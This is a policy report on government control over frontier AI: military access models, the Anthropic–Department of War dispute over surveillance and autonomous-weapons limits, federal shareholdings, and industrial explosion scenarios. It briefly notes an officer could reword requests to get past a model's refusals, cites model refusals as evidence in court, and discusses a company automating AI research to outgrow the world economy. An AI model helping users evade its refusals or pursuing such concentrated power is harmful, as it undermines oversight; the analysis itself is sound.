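Armed forces can obtain a model in four main ways. They can send requests to a commercial cloud service run by the developer or its cloud partner. They can install the same model on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. They can ask the developer for a model adapted to military work, usually with fewer refusals. Or they can train their own, from scratch or by training an open-weight model further. A reader can tell who is in command in each case by asking six practical questions.

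| Question | Commercial cloud service | Copy on a classified network | Military-specific model | Government-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | The developer or its cloud partner | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor | The government |
| Who can switch the model off? | The developer | The government | The government | The government |
| Who sets its refusals? | The developer | The developer, through training | The developer, to suit the customer | The government |
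| Who reads the logs? | The developer, within agreed limits | The government | The government | The government |
| Who may update it? | The developer, at any time | The developer supplies a new version, and the government decides whether to install it | The developer supplies a new version, and the government decides whether to install it | The government |
| Whose approval does a new use need? | The developer's, which it can enforce | The developer's, if the contract limits uses | The developer's, if the contract limits uses | Only the government's |

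These are the usual answers, and a contract can change most of them.

An air force might want a model to rank bombing targets when the supplier's terms forbid this. On a commercial cloud service, a filter may block the request, and the company may notice and close the account. On a classified network, nobody at the company sees the request. The model may still refuse because of its training, but an officer can reword the request or try another supplier's model. A military-specific model will probably comply, so the contract is the only remaining restriction. If the government trained the model itself, it has no supplier's terms to follow.

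The biggest change comes when a model moves onto a classified network, because the developer can no longer shut it off or see its logs. The developer may still have a contractual right to forbid certain uses, but it can't see a breach, so it has to rely on officials to honour the contract or on someone to report them.

A developer can't take back a model it has already installed for a customer, but it can withhold the next one. The installed copy doesn't improve and only the developer can train its successor, so this advantage grows as the model ages. Officials who want lasting command therefore need rights over future models too.

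### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

#### The contract

In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified US networks (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In July 2025 Anthropic and three other American AI companies each signed a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin in August, is the best public record of what the department received. It draws heavily on evidence that the government did not dispute. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Once a copy is in place, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the department's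 prompts. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for use.

The department already directed Claude Gov's daily operation, but Anthropic still trained the models and set the contractual limits on their use. The limits were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human direction.

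#### The two red lines

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude could gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets on their own, given the harm a mistake could do. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another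 supplier.

#### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

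Lin later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. Anthropic could have resisted a priority order by arguing that its usage limits were among its normal terms of sale. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to rule on that argument.

#### The designation

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed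 that ban.

Hegseth added that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. An order to keep supplying a customer is closer to a transfer of control than a ban is, because it takes away the company's choice of who gets its model. Amodei had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody tested whether the government could enforce the order.

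The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier on the grounds that an adversary might sabotage sensitive systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power. In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

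#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Section 3252 addresses covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

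Lin noted that the government had changed its argument. In a court declaration of 17 March, Michael claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger of future updates. Lin ruled that the wider punishment was unlawful but left the department free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the case under the 2018 act. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

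The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the two courts could reach different outcomes without contradicting each other on Section 3252. The appeals judges read the 2018 act as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk, not bad intent. They accepted as evidence Claude's refusals of researchers' requests at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation.

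Lin considered that record much weaker evidence. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. She also described an Anthropic executive questioning one military use of Claude in a conversation with a contractor. Anthropic did not try to stop that use, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to it.

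#### The position in late 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

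The Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling prevents agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban. On 20 November, a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are broader than the two restrictions in Lin's account of the negotiations.

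Neither court gave the government a right to use Claude for the two forbidden purposes, so Anthropic could still restrict how Claude was used, but it lost the government as a customer. The dispute may have had more effect on Anthropic's competitors, which could see the consequences of refusing.

### Who should define acceptable use

The government's first argument is that a supplier should not add its own restrictions because the military is already accountable to the public. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress can restrict military conduct by law. Michael objected especially to a suggestion at a December 2025 meeting that officials could phone Anthropic for permission if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a mission-critical supplier creates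 operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's case rests on a developer's knowledge of its own product. Amodei presented the limits as a judgement about how Claude behaves and fails, and accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. The department could also buy from another company. Seventeen former national security officials who served presidents of both parties supported Anthropic in a brief on 20 October. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that companies can't honour safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

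Much of the disagreement is about whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. It would be if the law already covered the dangerous uses and someone outside the department enforced it. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a departmental directive calling for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it. Amodei complained that surveillance law lags behind what AI can do. A clause allowing all lawful uses therefore gives the department the final say over how the models are used and some power to change what counts as lawful.

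The two sides also disagree about whether a contractual limit amounts to a veto over operations. The technical evidence favours Anthropic, since it could not see or stop a forbidden use of Claude Gov. Yet the department has a point about refusals, because training shapes how a model responds, and a commander can't negotiate when a model declines a request at a bad moment. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

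That concern applies to every outside supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. But the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply harmful updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If officials applied that reasoning consistently, they would have grounds to distrust any model the government had not trained. Government-trained models would give the military much more complete command than any contract with a developer could.

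### Other classified agreements

#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. It published parts of the agreement, which allow the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said its red lines included mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, though the published clauses tied the limit on weapons to existing law and policy. Within days it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

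In the published terms, OpenAI also said that the department would access the models only through the cloud, that the company would operate its own safety systems, and that its cleared staff would be involved. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" as "safety theater". The memo was not a technical review, and Amodei was a competitor who had just lost a customer.

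Compared with Anthropic, OpenAI accepted weaker contractual language but appears to have kept more technical control, because it runs a safety system that could stop a request. Who is in command depends on which side has the right to insist if that system blocks a request the department considers lawful, and this is not publicly known.

Google's position is harder to judge because it has not published its contract. By 1 May 2026, according to Harris and Cho, the department had agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other technology companies on classified systems. The Information reported in April, citing an unnamed source, that Google's contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no veto over lawful operations. The report fits Hegseth's January order, which makes a similar clause likely in the other agreements.

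If so, the department gained the final say over military uses of several companies' models in the first half of 2026, by agreement and without changing who owned or ran them. Hegseth's January order was an early sign of this because it stated, seven weeks before OpenAI's deal, the term that officials would demand from every company.

#### Mythos at the National Security Agency

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. It briefed senior officials on Mythos before any outside organisation received the model. That month, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy the model.

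The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a month earlier. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software vulnerabilities. Lin treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials' fear of sabotage was not genuine. However, officials might accept a supplier for testing software and still distrust it in battle.

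The terms of the NSA's access are not public, and reports that a spy agency "uses" a model don't show whether it runs its own copy or uses a service run by the developer. The NSA may well run its own copy, as military users did with Claude Gov, because an agency that looks for weaknesses in foreign networks would not want a supplier to read its prompts. In that case Anthropic would not know what the NSA was doing with the model. If the NSA instead used a service that Anthropic ran, the company could cut it off.

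| Arrangement | What is public | What outsiders must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | The main limits on use, Anthropic's lack of access, the testing process, the maximum value of the contract | The full contract, and most of the tasks |
| OpenAI's agreement | Selected clauses and the reliance on cloud access | Who prevails if a safety system blocks a lawful request |
| Google's agreement | Its existence, and a press account of some terms | Where the model runs and who sets its refusals |
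| The NSA's use of Mythos | Press reports that it began | The contract, the uses and who holds the weights |

Claude Gov is the best documented only because Anthropic sued.

### Why a large contract can be a false alarm

Less than eight months after its July 2025 contract with Anthropic, the department was trying to remove Claude from its systems. Anthropic had kept both of its red lines throughout. The contract had looked like a sign that the military was gaining influence over a frontier developer, since the department had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and other agencies were adopting its models.

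The $200 million headline figure also overstated the department's financial hold, because it was a ceiling over two years, not a guaranteed payment. Anthropic raised about 400 times as much, $81.3 billion, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small developer with few other customers might be unable to do without a contract of that size. The threat to Anthropic's sales to contractors was far more serious, as the company estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

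A model's use in combat also does not show who commands it. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's two restrictions were in force at the time.

A contract's terms are better evidence of a shift in control than its price. An "any lawful use" clause gives the government the final say over military uses. A right to keep the weights and train them further would let officials remove refusals, and an obligation to deliver future models would take away the developer's remaining leverage. The June 2026 memorandum on military AI already directs agencies to deny suppliers a unilateral off switch. Tender documents and template contract clauses may reveal these demands before companies sign, though news coverage usually focuses on the amount of money.

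### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at the head of the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had said in September that he would model the group on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces with troops and bases, but its role is to coordinate the work of federal agencies. His announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), gives it no power over companies, so Clayton's appointment is weaker evidence of intelligence control than it looks.

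Clayton's main job does not give him that power either. He advises the president and oversees the intelligence budget, but the NSA and several other agencies belong to the Department of War. He is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that the appointment's effect on AI companies was unclear.

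The appointment still changes who brings AI questions to the president. Clayton's predecessor, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist. Clayton has called AI a "national security issue" and rejected calls for a pause in development. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that an intelligence chief will now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The other leaders are Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. Michael's role is perhaps more significant than Clayton's, because he negotiated with Anthropic for the military and now helps manage the whole government's dealings with AI companies.

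This appointment did not transfer any of the six decisions to the government. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role of the federal government, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so its report should be due around early February 2027. A recommendation that intelligence agencies hold copies of frontier weights, or approve new uses of them, would be an early sign of a shift in control, since officials would still need contracts, an order or a law to carry it out.

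## Government shareholdings and influence over company leadership

Trump chose officials to coordinate AI policy, but each company's owners remained free to pick its managers. A government gains that power when it owns a company outright, as the US government owned the plants that made material for the first atomic bombs. It can also buy a small stake in a company or take special rights in it, and its control then depends much more on the terms of the stake than on its size.

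### What different stakes allow

A common share, the ordinary unit of ownership in a company, usually carries a right to any dividends and one vote in elections for the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. A passive shareholder keeps the financial benefits but gives up most of the influence, typically by promising to vote as the board recommends.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, and it gives the holder no vote until they buy the shares. Preferred shares pay their holders before common shareholders receive anything. They often carry no vote on ordinary business, but some convert into voting common shares.

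A board seat gives a government more say, because its nominee votes on executive appointments and reads confidential plans. The other directors can still outvote a single nominee, and US law requires every director to act in the company's interest. A golden share lets its holder veto certain listed decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The British government's single £1 share in the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, for example, lets it block changes to a rule that most directors must be British.

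The Trump administration has used all of these. Most of the examples below appear in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

| Kind of stake | Example | Say over the company's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Passive common shares | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel | Almost none |
| Warrants | A right to buy 5% of Lithium Americas, a mining company, in return for deferring its loan payments | None until the government buys the shares |
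| Convertible preferred shares | $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which makes rare-earth magnets | Usually little until the government converts them |
| Board seat | One director at US Steel | One vote among several |
| Golden share | US Steel | A veto over listed decisions |

### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, which made it the largest shareholder. The money came from grants and other support that the government had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that Intel described the holding in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The 433.3 million shares cost about $20.50 each. By April 2026 they were worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration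 weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

The government put pressure on Intel before it owned any of the company's shares. On 7 August Trump called for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. He changed his mind after the two met, and on 22 August he announced the stake. Briefing papers for Intel's directors have since become public through a shareholder lawsuit, and Primack (2026) quotes them in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. They record that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". They also record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that directors should weigh the benefits of having a friend in the administration, including help with customers. Notes of the full meeting remain sealed at Intel's request, so it is unclear how much the warning affected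 the directors' decision.

President Biden blocked the sale of US Steel to the Japanese company Nippon Steel in January 2025 on national security grounds, and Trump allowed it in June in return for a golden share. The government can name a director and veto decisions to idle plants, cut production or move jobs overseas, according to The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration threatened to use its veto.

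The US government has no claim on US Steel's profits, because Nippon Steel owns all the common shares, but it can keep a plant open. The government has billions of dollars at stake in Intel but does not have that power there.

A golden share in an AI developer could give a government a veto over the release of new models or the appointment of a chief executive from the day the share took effect. Officials could use the veto to keep a model off the market, but not to order the company to build a different one.

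### Special management shares in China

China's version of the golden share is officially called a special management share. A state-linked investor buys about 1% of a technology company's main domestic subsidiary and receives the right to name a director. In April 2021, such an investor bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that held licences for the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao, and named one of its three directors. Similar investors bought 1% of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo in 2020 and of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

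ByteDance also trains large AI models, so this may be the closest any state has come to holding a golden share in a frontier developer. It is unclear whether the director's rights extend to that work, because the subsidiary is best known for its apps. ByteDance has said that the stake does not affect its operations outside China.

Before it bought the shares, the Chinese state could already command these companies through regulation, which gave it the final say over what Chinese users may see. It licenses online news services and can remove an app from Chinese app stores. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A director on the board also gives officials earlier knowledge of a company's plans and a chance to object before it acts.

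### The federal portfolio

CBS News takes its figure of 41 companies from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Council on Foreign Relations count of 49 investments worth $30.8 billion since January 2025. The council counts deals rather than companies, and the government can make more than one deal with the same company.

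Many of the stakes are in critical minerals, chips and nuclear energy. In May 2026 the Commerce Department also agreed to give $2 billion in grants to nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, in return for shares. Of the six stakes CBS News describes in detail, only the one in US Steel carries a veto, which is a good reason not to treat a new federal stake as evidence that the government controls the company.

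Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the administration built its portfolio of shareholdings without legislation. Earlier governments usually bought into companies during wars or crises and with the approval of Congress, as in the bank rescues of 2008. He also compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams, because it regulates and buys from companies that compete with those it partly owns. DeHaven expects Democrats to investigate after they take control of Congress in January 2027.

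### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed reports that officials were considering government stakes in leading AI companies, describing "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) relays reports that White House officials had discussed the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which might pay dividends to American households. The company had proposed a similar "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper that April.

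Industry supporters of a US government stake in AI companies had in mind 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would have been worth $42.6 billion. Reuters reported in July that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about a government stake, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

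Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, to be paid in shares. Trump said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics. Owning half of a company's shares could give the government enormous power over its board, but only if the shares carried votes. Otherwise, the plan would transfer a great deal of wealth but leave the managers in place.

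In an interview TIME (2026) published on 1 October, Trump rejected nationalizing frontier laboratories. When asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic like the one in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Reportedly Wants The Fed To Stop Raising Rates*). At least in public, he has treated nationalizing a company and holding shares in it as different things. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, thinks the public may not see the difference. Fortune (2026) reported that Karp warned other technology executives in June that momentum favoured people who want to nationalize the laboratories.

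### Revenue as the purpose

Most of the AI proposals make more sense as ways to share profits than as ways to command companies. One model is Alaska's state fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend but doesn't run the oil companies. Trump has also described the Intel deal mostly in terms of money. According to the Italian news site TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*, he told TIME that the stake had already earned $60 billion and that he made such deals for the country.

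The dividends would be small, however. Split among about 134 million American households, a 5% holding in OpenAI would be worth roughly $318 each at the March valuation. A fund that paid out 4% of its value a year would send each household about $13. A 50% holding would pay each household about $127 a year. People who want the dividends to matter to ordinary families therefore have a reason to ask for larger stakes in more companies, and larger stakes give officials more power if the shares carry votes.

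A financial stake could make a government less willing to restrict a developer. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, and notes that holding it would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. The US government also tests frontier models before release and sometimes asks for delays. If it held shares in the developer, each delay could reduce their value.

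Fortune called a government stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The criticism applies to shares the government buys, because the payment would fund the company. OpenAI reportedly planned to donate the shares, which would bring it no cash, though officials might still feel obliged to rescue a company they partly owned.

### Whether any state owns part of a frontier developer

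As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the US government held a stake in any frontier developer. Other governments have invested in AI developers or their parent companies. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX bought into OpenAI in 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund bought into Anthropic in 2025. Humain, the Saudi state-backed company, invested in xAI. Norway's government pension fund owns more than 1% of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Several Chinese city governments have invested in Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models.

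These investors may receive information or friendly treatment, but there is no public evidence that any of them used its shares to gain the final say over a model. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its business, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold most of the votes in their companies through special shares. A 5% federal stake in any of the three would therefore not let officials choose a chief executive unless it came with extra rights.

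### The reinstatement of Jensen Huang

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. In November 2026, the US government influenced who would run the company without owning any of its shares.

Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia since he co-founded it in 1993, resigned as president, chief executive and director on 12 November. He had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that the Commerce Department blacklisted later that month. US officials suspect that she has links to Chinese intelligence, which Jensen Huang says he does not believe. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent successor. Its new chairman, Harvey Jones, said on an earnings call on 17 November that the board did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia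 board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026).

Trump argued for Huang's return at a press conference on 20 November. He, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials then spent the weekend lobbying on Huang's behalf, Osmonbekov writes, citing the Wall Street Journal. Trump told the newspaper he had promised the directors that his administration would not penalise Nvidia over any breaches of export-control or securities law if they took Huang back. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was investigating the company at the time.

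Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang. The company said the directors were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors would continue their investigation, and a new board committee would oversee security and export controls. Trump told CNBC that the board "decided to do what we wanted to do".

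Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

#### Influence or control

The board formally made the decision and had its own reasons to change its mind. Nvidia's share price had fallen, and Huang was widely seen as hard to replace. The directors also needed to know whether he was a security risk, and the government was best placed to tell them. Trump likes to take credit, so he may have exaggerated his part.

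Still, the board reversed itself six days after its chairman publicly ruled out Huang's return. A promise not to punish a company for one choice also gives it reason to fear punishment for the other. Primack concludes that Trump has already shown he can bully Nvidia's directors. The promise could only partly protect the company, since California's Department of Justice was making its own inquiries about chips reaching China and a later administration might reopen the federal inquiries.

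The public evidence shows that the government had strong influence, but not that the board had lost the final say. Huang was also the candidate many investors wanted, and the stock market rose on the news. The case for a transfer of control would be much stronger if the government had pressed Nvidia to accept an outsider whom its directors and shareholders opposed, and Nvidia had given in.

The White House was also acting against the wishes of many in Congress. Senators from both parties sharply questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked why the government had let him put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The president's accounts had bought at least $152,000 of Nvidia shares in September, which raised further doubts. The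 White House denied a conflict of interest, saying that outside institutions manage his investments.

#### The stake that came up afterwards

On the day of the reinstatement, Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late". Semafor, a news site, reported on 1 December that senior officials thought his remarks should be taken seriously, though nobody had yet raised the idea with Nvidia.

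To take a stake in Nvidia, officials would need a different mechanism from the one they used at Intel, because Nvidia has received no comparable grants that they could convert into shares. They do have power over its exports, and in 2025 they used it to secure 15% of the revenue from some chip sales to China, and then 25% for a more powerful chip.

### Whether equity comes before control

General Motors is a useful earlier case because the US government came to own most of the company. In March 2009, while the carmaker depended on federal loans, the Obama administration asked its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to step down, and he did. The government received about 61% of the reorganised company that July. It helped choose the new board but promised to stay out of daily management, and it sold its last shares in December 2013.

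| Company | Source of the government's power | Evidence of influence | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Emergency loans | The chief executive left in March 2009 | About 61% in July 2009 |
| ByteDance | Licences and content rules | The state regulated its apps before 2021 | 1% of a subsidiary in April 2021 |
| US Steel | Power to block a foreign purchase | The buyer accepted a veto in June 2025 | Golden share in the same deal |
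| Intel | Unpaid grants | The board accepted the terms in August 2025 | 9.9% in the same deal |
| Nvidia | Export rules and investigations | The board reinstated Huang in November 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

In each of these cases, the government already had power over the company because it could withhold money or refuse permission. It took its stake afterwards or in the same deal, rather than starting as a passive shareholder and gaining control later. Ordinary shares therefore look nearly independent of control. A golden share, by contrast, transfers control of the listed decisions when its veto takes effect, so it confirms a transfer that outsiders could have anticipated only by watching the negotiations.

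Five cases are too few to rule out the opposite order, and they all involve pressure that became public. A passive stake might still lead to control if the company ran short of money and needed its largest shareholder's help, or if a later administration renegotiated the terms. Observers would learn more about government influence over AI developers from the developers' dependence on federal loans, licences or contracts than from the size of the government's stake.

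When a government takes a stake in a company, the terms are usually easier to find than other evidence of influence. Listed companies must report major agreements within four business days. Private companies don't have to, but a golden share normally appears in the company's charter, which is a public record in Delaware, where most large American companies register. Conversations between officials and directors leave no such record. The public learned of Trump's calls to Huang ten days after the board had reinstated him, when Huang described them to senators.

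## Automated factories and weapons production

Many of the companies in which the US government has taken shares mine minerals, make chips or produce energy. None of them trains frontier models, but once AI can run physical industry, that industry could matter a great deal to the control of AI.

Factories run by AI would be a late sign, because an AI able to do every factory job would already be at work in data centres. By then, developers or governments would have spent years deciding which models to train and when to release them. How the AI is used would still be open, because whoever can redirect a factory can switch it from making cars to making missiles.

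### The industrial explosion

Today, a country's supply of workers limits how many factories it can run. If AI and robots could do the work, factories could build more robots and factories, which could then build still more. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill divide this industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots and factories without human labor, and finally machines assemble goods atom by atom.

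In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the speed of the middle phase. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium, for example, might include electricity, ore and machining. If robots supply the labour, an economy can put all its output into new capacity, and Binder uses the tables to calculate how quickly it could double in size. With American production methods from 2017, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

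The start would be slower because the economy has few robots of this kind and few machine tools to build them. Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He argues in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* that energy is the tightest bottleneck of any sector with current technology.

The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) describes competition in AI as increasingly a contest for energy, land, water, semiconductors and minerals. These inputs favour governments, which grant land-use permits, regulate electricity grids and buy most heavy weapons. Governments also have a motive to act, since a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means producing four times as much, including arms. Binder adds that full automation would make rulers less dependent on taxpayers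 and soldiers, much as oil revenue already does in some countries.

Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much. Binder replies that their models assume workers can't be manufactured. He also thinks a few tasks that are hard to automate would limit growth less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again.

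Permits may give states only limited power over companies. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) does report that local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of AI infrastructure projects. But Binder points out that a company refused by one state can build in the next, and that a country which bans robots may watch a rival build them. Local governments often end up paying companies to come. A national government has more power because a company can't escape it by moving to another state.

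### Could a company own the capacity?

Private firms own most factories now and might own the automated ones too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how one company could become larger than the rest of the world economy. The company would gain a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its own research and buying up most of the compute. It would then use that lead to acquire factories, robots and other physical capital before a competitor caught up.

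The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would need to double its holdings every month to reach $512 trillion in nine months. If its capital instead doubled once a year, close to Binder's estimate, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought called the outcome unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" in its post, and a later note rated it somewhat more plausible because the company might have AI well beyond human level by then.

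A company has one advantage over a country, in that its managers can coordinate more easily. But it would need months or years without government interference to build an industrial base that could produce arms. According to the post, the government would have "very strong national security reasons to intervene".

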